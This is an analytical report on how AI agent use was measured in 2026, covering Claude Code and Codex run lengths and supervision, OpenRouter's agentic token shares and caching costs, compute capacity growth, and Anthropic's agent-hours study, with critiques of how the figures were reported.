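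The 94-minute figure does not show that the longest turns doubled between January and April, because Jellyfish counts idle gaps and samples companies rather than all Claude Code users. Its records also have no field showing whether a person or a program started the agent, so they may include some unattended runs. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent was repeating a check every ten minutes without producing anything.

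Jellyfish's trend over time also looks less smooth than Anthropic's. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length held steady at about 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish suggests that people test how long a new model can run until they find a stable range. Alternatively, the heaviest users may have switched first, which would produce a spike even if nobody changed how they worked.

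People were much less involved in the long turns. Jellyfish classes supervision as low when a person is active for at most 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, compared with 9% of the shortest 90%. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but only about 1% of a 90-minute one. Still, repeated human input does not explain the length of most of the longest turns.

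Jellyfish also describes long-running agents as more productive. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times the average of 0.020 for the shortest 90%. But the long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, and Jellyfish's percentiles imply that the short ones averaged no more than about four, so the long turns produced fewer commits per minute. They may still save people time, because users can do something else while the agent works.

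### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI publishes the total time agents run for each user in a day. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had turns running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. This total includes pauses of up to 30 minutes within a turn and excludes non-interactive turns. It could come from one long run or from about 35 requests of the average length in Zhu and colleagues' logs, so it doesn't directly measure how long Codex runs before a person steps in.

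OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, equivalent to nearly three agents working around the clock and up almost 88% since April 7. Outside the company, daily running time was much lower, and the median user ran Codex only intermittently. Running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% among users in organizations and about 50% among individuals over the study period. Many users also request tasks of more than an hour, but those lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

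A day can contain 71 hours of agent work because one person can run several agents at once. This also changes supervision, because a person with five agents cannot watch them all closely. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of Codex users within OpenAI had at least five agents working at once, and 10.7% never had more than one. Among users outside OpenAI, 67.4% of those in organizations and 63.9% of individuals never had two turns overlap for more than 30 seconds.

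Earlier that month, OpenAI gave the press a figure that is hard to reconcile with this one. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of users ran more than one Codex task at once at some point during the day. The press figure may be based on a looser definition of a task or a more active group of users. Johnston and colleagues' figure is the better guide because they explain how they calculated it.

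Usage data from Cursor, a coding tool with built-in agents, shows a similar divide. Among its most engaged users, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. Cursor's overview of the data doesn't include run lengths.

Cursor shows users a record for their longest-running agent, but it is a poor measure of how long an agent runs autonomously. The record appears to measure the longest series of billed model requests in which each request starts within an hour of the start of the previous one, according to a reply to Artemonim's bug report on the company's forum, *The record for the longest-running agent on cursor.com/profile has not been updated*. A series could therefore continue through several messages from the user, while a single command that ran for more than an hour would break it.

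### Runs that last for hours or days

No aggregate figures on turn length from the second half of 2026 appear to be public for Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Developers have published only individual cases, which show that very long runs are possible but not how common they are.

*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, November 2026) describes a single prompt that kept Claude Code and its subagents working for 23 hours. The turn used about 275 times as many tokens as the average session in Zhu and colleagues' logs, and 22 long-lived subagents accounted for about two thirds of the turn's tokens. An earlier account by jhneves, *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, describes a Codex agent that spent 42 hours and 17 minutes restructuring a large software project without interruption. The developer had given it a detailed plan and the project already had extensive tests,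 so the agent could check its work along the way.

Long runs can contain little work by the model. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed Claude Code agents one night as they built 11 features for a phone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time, or just under four hours. The rest included builds, tests, checks in a phone simulator and idle time between messages. An AI agent sorted the time into categories and estimated that it had misclassified about 10%. After Blahunka changed the process, the next run produced twice as many features, so a shorter run could have done the same work.

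Another agent managed that night's work, approving each plan and sending the next instruction. In such a setup, an agent can finish one turn and start another without a person stepping in. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which software kept a coding agent running for tens of hours. The model frequently ended its turn and waited for a user, and each time the software told it to continue. After a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into loops, so the researchers restarted its session every hour and let it keep notes in saved files. Counting turns would split this work into many short pieces, even though no person needed to reply between them.

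Turn length can seriously understate how long an agent works without human input. The error is probably largest for scheduled and background agents, which often receive messages from an automatic process or another program instead of a user. However, automated tasks do not necessarily run long. On the general-purpose platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, they were typically shorter than tasks that users started.

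There appears to be no public figure for how long scheduled or other non-interactive Claude Code runs last, though Anthropic says that finding a way to measure non-interactive use is a priority for its future research. The February data on supervision is also less current because the product has since changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic demonstrated a new auto mode for Claude Code and a way to continue a session from a phone. Auto mode may reduce how often people need to approve actions, and phone access makes it easier for them to step in when they are away from their desks.

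## How much of the traffic through an API router comes from agents?

Agentic API keys accounted for 76% of the 790 trillion tokens that passed through the API router OpenRouter in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). An API key is the code that identifies a customer's software to the service. A router counts every request, whether a person, a schedule or another program started the work, so its data can include the background runs that studies of interactive sessions leave out.

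Agents therefore account for a clear majority of OpenRouter's tokens, but most of those tokens are text that the agents had already read. Agents probably still accounted for a minority of the text that models wrote on OpenRouter in September 2026. OpenRouter also carries only a small and unusual part of the world's AI traffic.

### Signs of agents in 100 trillion tokens

In December 2025, OpenRouter published a study of its traffic with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. *State of AI* analyzes 100 trillion tokens and mainly covers the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers used metadata on billions of requests, such as the model, the time, the number of tokens read and written, and whether the reply called a tool. They never saw the text of prompts or replies.

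OpenRouter labeled only about 0.25% of prompts and replies by subject. It ran at most the first 1,000 characters through a Google text classifier, which assigned categories such as programming or translation. The sample came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices, so it probably underrepresents companies with strict privacy rules. The labels were consistent only from May 2025, so the study's starting figure for programming is less reliable than its later ones.

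| Sign of agent use | Earlier | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens going to reasoning models | negligible in early 2025 | over 50% |
| Share of tokens used for programming | about 11% in early 2025 | over 50% |
| Average prompt | about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 | over 6,000 tokens |
| Average reply | about 150 tokens in early 2024 | about 400 tokens |

The study also tracks the share of tokens in requests whose reply ended with a tool call, and describes tool use as rising. This is the most direct sign of agent traffic, because every reply in an agent's loop except the last calls a tool. But a chatbot that looks up the weather also makes a tool call, and in the metadata that single lookup looks the same as the fortieth step of a coding job.

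The typical request on OpenRouter in late 2025 probably did not come from an agent, even if agents already accounted for much of the token volume. *State of AI* concludes that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, but its own figures are evidence against this. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while the average request had about 6,000. If programming accounted for half of all tokens, it could have made up only about 15% of requests. The other 85% would have averaged about 3,500 tokens, far below the median of 70,000 on the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied.

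### How OpenRouter labels agents

OpenRouter's 2026 figures use a different method. Each month, the company labels every API key as agentic, human or mixed. The signals it uses include how often a key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly its requests follow one another, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenRouter uses seven signals and has not published their weights, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the labels.

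The label applies to a whole key, so one error can misclassify a lot of traffic. A company might send thousands of customers' chats through one key, and those requests would arrive as quickly as an agent's. Neither "agentic" nor "human" describes bulk translation of product descriptions well, because nobody is typing, but the software doesn't use tools or run in a loop. The agentic label also doesn't mean that an agent works unsupervised.

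The labels are hard to reconcile with the earlier study. In October 2025, 8% of tokens were labelled agentic, when programming already accounted for around half. Developers were using coding agents widely by then, so either much of the programming traffic came from plain chat, or many keys that carried agent work were labelled human or mixed. In the second case, some of the later increase in agentic traffic could come from relabelling. A key whose agent use grew from 40% to 60% of its tokens might switch from mixed to agentic, and all of its tokens would then count as agentic.

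Relabelling cannot explain most of the growth, though. OpenRouter's total for October 2026 was nearly 25 times its total for January, which implies about 32 trillion tokens in January. Agentic keys alone accounted for about 600 trillion in October. Even if every token in January had come from an agent, agent traffic would have grown about 19-fold in nine months.

### Agents overtake people

Agents used more tokens than people on OpenRouter for the first time on February 6, 2026. By August 10, agentic keys were using 7.3 trillion tokens a day and human keys 1.4 trillion, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. These figures come from Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data. Agentic use had grown 14-fold since February 6, and human use 2.8-fold.

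Agentic tokens grew fourteenfold over the 185-day period, doubling about every 49 days. Human tokens nearly tripled, doubling about every 125 days, so people were not giving up chat on the router. Their share fell only because agents' use grew so much faster.

| Date | Agentic tokens for each human token | Agentic share of all OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | – | 8% |
| February 6, 2026 | about 1 | – |
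| August 10, 2026 | 5.2 | – |
| Last week of September 2026 | about 7 | – |
| October 2026 | – | 76% |

Agentic traffic seems to have kept growing at much the same pace after August. The October figures imply an average of about 19 trillion agentic tokens a day, which would mean that traffic had doubled about every 47 days since August 10.

Agents had 84% of the combined agentic and human tokens in August, but that total leaves out mixed keys. If the ratio of agentic to human tokens was still about 7 to 1 in October, human keys had about 11% of all tokens and mixed keys about 13%. With the same mixed share in August, agentic keys would have had about 73% of all tokens. Agents overtook people on February 6, but because some traffic was in mixed keys, agents must still have had less than half of the total at that point.

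People also use AI less for work during the summer holidays, which could have inflated the August ratio. If the earlier doubling times had continued, the ratio would have reached about 8 by the end of September, but OpenRouter reported about 7. The shortfall is consistent with a small holiday effect, but if the holidays had greatly inflated the August ratio, it would probably have dropped when people returned to work.

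### Daily or weekly, 2025 or 2026

Articles about the August figures disagree on whether they are daily or weekly. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* puts agent usage at 7.3 trillion tokens a week. The confusion probably arises because Walker's chart shows a seven-day moving average, which smooths out the difference between weekdays and weekends but is still an amount per day.

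Agents and people together used 8.7 trillion tokens, a figure that fits other counts of OpenRouter's traffic only if it is a daily total. In that case, monthly traffic was about 260 trillion tokens, close to the 250 trillion that Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* gives for summer 2026. A weekly total would come to only 37 trillion a month. OpenRouter advertised more than 300 trillion a month on its homepage in early September. At about the same time, weekly volume reached 137 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). If 8.7 trillion were the weekly total, traffic would have had to grow about 16-fold in a month to reach that volume.

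Dividing the August figures by their growth since February gives about half a trillion tokens each for agents and people on the day of the crossover. The total, about one trillion, also roughly matches the router's daily average in January.

The mistake affects how concentrated the traffic appears. According to the article with the weekly figures, the application Hermes Agent used 1.5 trillion tokens in a week, about 20% of agent traffic. If agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day, they used about 51 trillion a week, and Hermes Agent's share was about 3%. The August ratio therefore depends much less on a single application than the article suggests.

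Some coverage also gets the year of the crossover wrong. Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026) puts it in February 2025, which is very unlikely because agentic keys still accounted for only 8% of OpenRouter's tokens in October 2025. OpenRouter's own chart and a16z's version of the data both point to 2026.

Walker's figures compare the total token use of two groups of keys. They don't count tasks, so people could still have started most of the tasks in chat. It is therefore another misreading to say, as Rijo (2026) does in *AI agents use five times more tokens than humans, OpenRouter data shows*, that agents use nearly five times as many tokens "per task".

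### Why agents read the same text so often

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history and sends the whole history again. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second sends 4,000 and the fiftieth sends 100,000. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. Only 100,000 of them are new, so about 96% are repeats.

Providers can avoid most of the repeated work through prompt caching. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. The provider stores those results for a while, and if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text, the model reuses them and processes only what follows. Providers pass on part of the saving to customers. For current leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, OpenRouter lists cached tokens at no more than a tenth of the price of new input.

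At a tenth of the price, the 2.45 million repeated tokens cost as much as 245,000 new ones. Adding the 100,000 new tokens brings the total to the equivalent of 345,000 full-price tokens, about 14% of the 2.55 million the agent sent. At Claude Sonnet 5's price of $2 per million input tokens, the agent's input costs $0.69 instead of $5.10.

| Price of a cached token | Input cost of the 50-call run, as a share of full price |
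|---|---|
| Same as new input (no caching) | 100% |
| One tenth (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14% |
| One twentieth (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol) | 9% |
| One fiftieth (DeepSeek, as of September 2026) | 6% |

These savings assume that the provider reuses every repeated token. The prompt has to match exactly from the beginning, so putting the current time near the top can force the model to process everything after it again. If a tenth of the repeated tokens missed the cache, the input cost at Sonnet 5's prices would rise from 14% to 22% of the full price. The calculation also leaves out the extra fee that some providers charge to store new text.

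Resending the history also makes tokens a poor measure of how much work agents do. If the agent made 100 calls instead of 50, it would read four times as many tokens (10.1 million). Agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew 14-fold from February to August, but if the average run had doubled in length, the number of runs would have needed to grow only about 3.5-fold. Agent software that shortens or summarises old history would weaken this effect.

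Cached tokens rose from close to 60% of agentic tokens on OpenRouter in January to just under 90% in September. Providers also became much better at caching, so the increase doesn't show that agents were repeating themselves more. The median provider reused 44% of agentic prompt tokens in January and 85% in September. Many of the uncached tokens in January were probably repeats too, and customers paid full price for them.

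### What the token ratio is worth in money

Caching greatly reduces the agents' lead when traffic is measured by spending. For August, Walker put the cached share of agentic tokens at about 70%, while PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* repeats a16z's figure of more than 85%. The two figures appear to come from different ways of counting. Since the share was close to 60% in January and nearly 90% in September, the higher figure seems more plausible for August.

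Weighting tokens by price, with each cached token counted as a tenth of a new one, lowers the ratio of 5.2 to 1. If 70% of agentic tokens came from the cache, the ratio falls to 5.2 × (0.30 + 0.07), or about 1.9. If 85% did, it falls to 5.2 × (0.15 + 0.085), or about 1.2.

Both results assume that no human traffic came from the cache. Some must have, because chat also resends its history. Accounting for this would make human use cheaper and raise both ratios. In September, new prompt text made up more than half of human tokens and output around 12%, so at most 38% was cached text. With 38% cached, the two ratios would be about 2.9 and 1.9.

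Caching alone would make 1.9 and 1.2 lower bounds, but the calculation also ignores the higher price of output. Sonnet 5 output costs $10 per million tokens, five times as much as new input, and makes up only around 1% of agentic tokens. OpenRouter calculates that a million agentic tokens with the typical September mix cost about $0.51 at these prices. A million human tokens would cost between $2.28 and $2.96, depending on how many came from the cache. At September's ratio of about seven agentic tokens to each human one, agents would therefore have cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as people. With the same mix in August, agents and people would have cost about the same.

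The estimates below show which kind of text accounts for agents' lead in late September 2026. They cover agentic and human keys on OpenRouter and exclude mixed keys.

| Unit | Agents' share |
|---|---|
| All tokens | about 88% |
| Cached input | at least 94% |
| New input | 49–63% |
| Output, including reasoning | about 37% |
| Cost at Claude Sonnet 5 prices | 55–61% |

Nearly all of the agents' lead comes from rereading text. Agents took in between half and two thirds of the new text, and people's requests produced most of the output. The output estimate is sensitive to rounding. If output was 0.5% or 1.5% of agentic tokens instead of 1%, agents' share of output would be 23% or 47%, still below half.

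The cost estimate assumes that agents and people use the same model, but they may not. If agents tend to use cheaper models, their share of spending would be smaller than estimated. OpenRouter's revenue from each group would show the actual shares, but its newsletter gives a price example instead.

Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, paid token use on the router rose 44-fold while total spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Token use doubled about every 58 days and spending about every 108. The average price per token fell by 83%. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% while spending barely changed. Caching and the growing share of agents probably explain much of the drop in price, and a move to cheaper models could explain the rest.

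### Whose traffic the router carries

OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, estimated in SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* that the router handles about 1% of the world's AI model use. It carried 28 trillion tokens a week at the time, around June 2026, and 210 trillion in the week to November 22, so its share may have grown. In October 2025, OpenRouter processed one trillion tokens a day and OpenAI's API alone processed 8.6 trillion, according to a16z's *The State of AI*, the post that launched the 2025 study.

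OpenRouter's customers are not a random sample of global traffic. If they were, even 1% of that traffic would be more than enough to measure the agents' share. SaaStr treats the data as a fair proxy for global trends because half of the volume comes from the United States and half from elsewhere. But that geographic spread doesn't correct for the kind of customer who uses a router, typically a developer who wants to switch between many companies' models.

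This selection affects the agents' share in both directions. Questions typed into ChatGPT go straight to OpenAI, so router data leaves out most ordinary chat, which makes agents look more common than they are. But it also leaves out developers who use Claude Code or Codex through a subscription, since their requests go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two products account for a lot of agent use, so this omission makes agents look less common. Nobody outside the large developers has the figures to tell which omission is larger.

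Low prices probably raise the router's agent share. People whose agents read millions of tokens per job have a strong reason to look for a cheap model, and OpenRouter offers many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the week to November 22, the Chinese models among the router's nine most used carried 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and two DeepSeek models ranked first and second. In the 13 months to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13% of weekly tokens. When a heavy agent user moves to the router for a cheaper model, the router's agent share rises even if overall agent use hasn't changed.

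The human traffic is unusual as well. In the 2025 study, roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens sent to open-weight models, partly because these models often have looser content filters. Roleplay conversations can be long, and each new message resends the story so far. These users probably use more tokens than the average chatbot user, so the router's ratio of agentic to human tokens could be lower than it would be if the same agents were compared with ordinary chat.

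Growth rates on OpenRouter also include developers who switch from other providers, which adds to the router's traffic but not to the world's. The 14-fold increase between February and August therefore combines growth in agent use with growth in the router's own business. The mix of models can also change quickly. In one week described in a16z's *Open Source Rising*, models from the Chinese company MiniMax had gone from almost none of the market on the router to about a quarter of it. The post acknowledges that OpenRouter captures only a subset of token use. Lambert compiles such data on a public dashboard that includes OpenRouter's, and in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) he calls all current measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

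The companies behind the figures also benefit from the trend they describe. OpenRouter earns money when developers send it more traffic, and a16z gains if OpenRouter's value rises. Sacra reports that the payments company Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for roughly $10 billion. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* treats the August numbers as cross-verified because five outlets published matching figures, but all five drew on Walker's data, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the numbers. However, OpenRouter has published the caching figures that make the agents' lead look much smaller.

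OpenAI's data offer a partial outside comparison, because Johnston and colleagues also reported output tokens, which exclude rereading. The router's estimated 37% for September lies between Codex's June shares for individuals (16.5%) and outside organizations (63.3%), which is plausible for a service that both hobbyists and companies use. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures divide the traffic by product and OpenRouter's by the behaviour of each key.

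## Is the shift visible in spending, computing capacity and workplaces?

Measures independent of OpenRouter also suggest that agent use is growing rapidly, most clearly in coding and at the companies that build the models. They don't confirm OpenRouter's 76% figure, because few providers or employers report agent use separately from other AI use. Several of these measures are also growing more slowly than OpenRouter's agentic traffic.

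### Did spending on agents overtake spending on ChatGPT?

OpenAI's Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise output tokens in June 2026, according to OpenAI's enterprise data page. *AgentX*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), credits a chart to that page and claims above it that OpenAI's enterprise customers began to spend more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. The page does not support this claim. It measures output tokens, and its text includes no spending figure and no April date. The claim is probably a misreading of a chart about tokens.

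Codex could plausibly have passed ChatGPT in output tokens in April. Its 64% share in June means it produced about 1.8 tokens for every one from ChatGPT. Codex's weekly users were doubling about every two months. If its output grew at the same pace while ChatGPT's stayed level, the two would have been equal in the second half of April.

Spending on agents may have overtaken spending on chatbots at a different time than output did. An agent reads far more text than a chatbot for each token it writes. Agent traffic cost two to three times as much per output token as human traffic, at the list prices and September traffic mix OpenRouter used for its estimates. If companies paid for both ChatGPT and Codex by the token at similar rates, spending on agents would have moved ahead when Codex produced only about 30% of the output. If they paid a fixed price per employee for ChatGPT, the date would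 depend on that price.

Willison (2026) notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that enterprise customers now pay API prices, so heavy use by staff directly raises the company's bill. Willison links this to stories of companies surprised by how much their employees' use cost.

The typical developer's bill is still modest. Companies spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day on Claude Code, according to Anthropic's customer guide *Manage costs effectively*, and 90% of users stay below $30 a day. The monthly average of $150 to $250 per developer implies roughly 12 to 19 days of use a month. The mean session in Zhu and colleagues' logs cost $9.70 at list prices, so $13 buys little more than one such session, and the average enterprise developer is therefore not running many agents all day.

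Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that the estimated daily bill was about $6 some months earlier. Rojas attributes the increase to longer sessions and more automated workflows. More expensive models or a different set of customers could also have raised the average, so the doubling is only weak evidence that each developer delegates more.

Spending has grown much faster inside OpenAI, if use is valued at API prices. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. The estimate comes from a breakpoint fit, which allows the growth rate to change at some date and measures the trend on each side. Because the change was recent, the new rate is based on a short stretch of data.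 The dollar values are what an outside customer would have paid, and OpenAI's staff have no usage limits. A year of monthly doubling would multiply the total by about 4,000, so this pace is very unlikely to last.

### What the providers' token totals leave out

OpenAI's API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute in early 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Mix That Looked Different a Year Ago*. The figure appears to come from *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026), a note OpenAI's chief revenue officer published in April. That rate is about 150 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter carried 28 trillion a week around June, so OpenAI's API alone was handling at least five times as much.

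OpenAI's API processed 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, a16z reported. The later figure is about 2.5 times as large, which implies a doubling time of four and a half months. The router's agentic tokens doubled about every seven weeks between February and August. The API total's slower growth does not mean that agent use grew slowly at OpenAI, because the periods only partly overlap and the total includes non-agent use.

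The total combines agent calls with other uses, such as a retailer's customer-service chatbot or a company's bulk translation. It also combines text that models read with text they write, and new text with repeats. If agents had produced all of the traffic, runs that were 60% longer could account for the whole 2.5-fold increase without any additional runs, because agents reread their history at every call.

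AlgeriaTech also reports that Codex reached 3 million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, "up from effectively zero" at the start of the quarter. Three million is plausible, but a start near zero is not. If Codex grew at the rate that Johnston and colleagues measured and had 3 million users at the end of March, it had more than a million at the start of the year.

### What agents ask of a data center

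SemiAnalysis built AgentX to test how well chips and software handle agent traffic. Earlier versions of its benchmark sent the hardware single requests of fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Quilici and colleagues replaced these with agentic coding traffic, in which a model makes many connected calls, uses tools and sometimes starts bursts of subagents. They spent more than $3 million on the dataset and released it publicly in August 2026.

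The context, meaning all the text a model receives in a call, can reach a million tokens or more in these traces. More than 95% of the input comes from the cache, whereas in the earlier benchmark's 8,000-token request, the chips had to process every token from scratch. At a 95% hit rate, the chips have to process only 5,000 tokens of a 100,000-token context, but the system has to store the results for the other 95,000 and retrieve them quickly.

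Zhu and colleagues' logs also support this description, with history making up more than 99% of the median call's input. The median provider on OpenRouter did less well, reusing 85% of agentic prompt tokens in September, a little after SemiAnalysis released its traces. The difference could come from the kind of work, since long coding sessions repeat more text than short office tasks, or from providers discarding stored results too soon.

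The traces cannot show how common agents are, because SemiAnalysis chose to test agentic coding. Quilici and colleagues say that such workloads "now dominate traffic for production inferencing" (running a finished model for its users), but the only evidence they offer with that statement is the spending claim. Their technical results are more useful, because they explain why a data center well suited to chat may handle agents badly.

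### How fast is the capacity to run agents growing?

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to an estimate from November 2026 by Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, for Epoch AI. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period, measured as the number of 8-bit operations chips can perform per second. (Numbers stored in eight bits are less precise but quicker to process, and are common in running AI models.)

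Li combined chip sales, which show how much hardware of each type has reached customers, with Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which rates how well each type runs AI models. The index is useful because gains in this performance can be much larger than a chip's raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Raw speed doesn't reflect how much data a chip can hold in memory or how quickly it can move that data, and both matter a great deal when an agent works with a long history.

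Suppose all chips together could perform 100 units of arithmetic at the start of the year and 260 at the end. If each unit still supported the same amount of agent work, capacity for agent work would have grown 2.6-fold. For it to grow 4.6-fold, each unit must support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before. In proportional terms, a little over half of the growth therefore came from more arithmetic, and the rest came from hardware better suited to agent work.

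Chip sales give some independent support for the lower figure. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold surge in 2023. If sales grow steadily, the total stock eventually grows at about the same rate. Counting chips instead of computing power would give a different growth rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled.

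| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tokens on OpenRouter | February to August 2026 | 14-fold | 7 weeks |
| Codex weekly users | January to June 2026 | over 5-fold | about 2 months |
| Tokens on OpenAI's API, all uses | October 2025 to early 2026 | about 2.5-fold | about 4.5 months |
| Capacity to run agents, worldwide | one year, published November 2026 | 4.6-fold | about 5.5 months |
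| 8-bit computing capacity, worldwide | same year | 2.6-fold | about 9 months |

Estimates of computing capacity give an upper limit on agent use, not the actual amount, because the same chips can also be used to answer chat messages, make videos or train new models, and some are idle at any given time.

Agent use worldwide, however, probably did not grow as fast as it did on OpenRouter. Agentic tokens there grew 14-fold in six months, while the world's computing capacity would have grown about 2.1-fold at Li's rate. If every token needed the same computing power, agent use worldwide could have grown 14-fold only if agents had started with at most 15% of capacity, and a 15% share would have had to grow to 100%. Caching allows for faster growth, because models don't have to process cached text afresh. Cached tokens rose from close to 60% of OpenRouter's agentic tokens in January to between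 70% and 85% in August, so the text that models did have to process afresh grew perhaps 5- to 11-fold. Even that is much faster than capacity grew, and it fits with OpenRouter gaining customers who had previously bought their model calls elsewhere.

Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Providers could catch up for a while by using chips more fully and moving some work to smaller models. After that, agent use can keep growing faster than capacity only if agents use less computing power per task or displace other uses.

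### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic offers the most detailed account of a workplace where agents already do much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to 1.

The result depends heavily on how hours are counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method. The researchers included only interactive sessions that employees had started themselves. They counted the time the model spent generating output and running tools, but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They counted each subagent's time separately, so three subagents working in parallel for an hour added three agent hours. They calculated human hours as 40 per employee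 per week.

The average employee had 240 agent hours a week, or six for each hour of a 40-hour work week. That is equivalent to 1.4 agents running day and night. In research, the figure was 760 hours, or about 4.5 agents. If employees worked 50 hours a week, the average ratio would fall from 6 to 4.8.

These are averages, and other data suggest a typical employee may be far below them. The 240 hours come to about 34 a day. At OpenAI, the median employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent turns on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours on an average day. The two companies may treat subagents differently, and Anthropic's figure is from two months later. But if use at Anthropic is as uneven as at OpenAI, a small group of staff with large teams of subagents could account for much of the total.

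Agents at Anthropic also spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. An hour-long session would contain about 12 minutes of agent work on average.

The amount of agent work therefore depends on whether the researchers counted waits of less than half an hour. If the six hours contain only generation and tool use, they are all agent work. But if they also include shorter waits, and these made up 80% of the counted time, only about 1.2 hours of agent work remain for each employee hour. Park describes the method as counting generation and tool time, which suggests that the shorter waits were excluded, but a 30-minute cutoff would be more useful in a measure that included some waiting.

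Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that they never discuss whether idle agents are a problem for the business. The business pays for neither model calls nor a salary while an agent waits, so an employee might sensibly keep ten sessions open and return to each when convenient. On that view, the 80% partly reflects how cheap it is to start another agent.

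Human attention is also scarce relative to the amount of text agents produce. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) converts agents' output into reading time at 250 words a minute. Even nontechnical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents used by engineering and research staff produced some 8.5 million output tokens per person per week, which would take 424 hours to read. A week has 168 hours, so people can never read most of this text.

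Some employees have responded by working on the agents themselves, for example by writing instructions for them, planning their work and building tools to monitor them. This "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between fall 2025 and spring 2026. These figures come from a model that labeled 2,000 chats based on one-line summaries.

### How fast Anthropic got there, and why other companies may not

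Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that agents' working hours passed those of humans in March and were six times as high by August. The March figure includes every agent session, as Dominguez explains, even those that ran without an employee directing them, while the August figure includes only sessions that individual employees direct. Growth between March and August was therefore probably larger than the two figures suggest. If total agent hours had only just matched human hours in March, employee-directed agent hours were at most about equal to human hours. The ratio of employee-directed agent hours to human hours then rose about sixfold or more in five months, doubling in under two months, and the August ratio for all sessions must have been above six.

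Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy because it has rebuilt its work around AI. There are good reasons to doubt that others will change as quickly. Anthropic makes the model its employees use, and much of its work is software and research, where agents can run code and check the results. Dominguez notes that agents spent many of their hours on jobs such as filling in tests, maintaining infrastructure code and translating whole codebases. A hospital or a construction company has little work of that kind. One Anthropic employee also described an "eternal pressure" to move quickly and use Claude for everything, which would raise agent hours whether or not every task benefited.

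Anthropic also tripled in size in a year and now has more than 3,500 employees. New staff may have arrived already used to agents, and the mix of jobs may have shifted. Park points out that Anthropic published only aggregated figures, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis or test other definitions of an agent hour.

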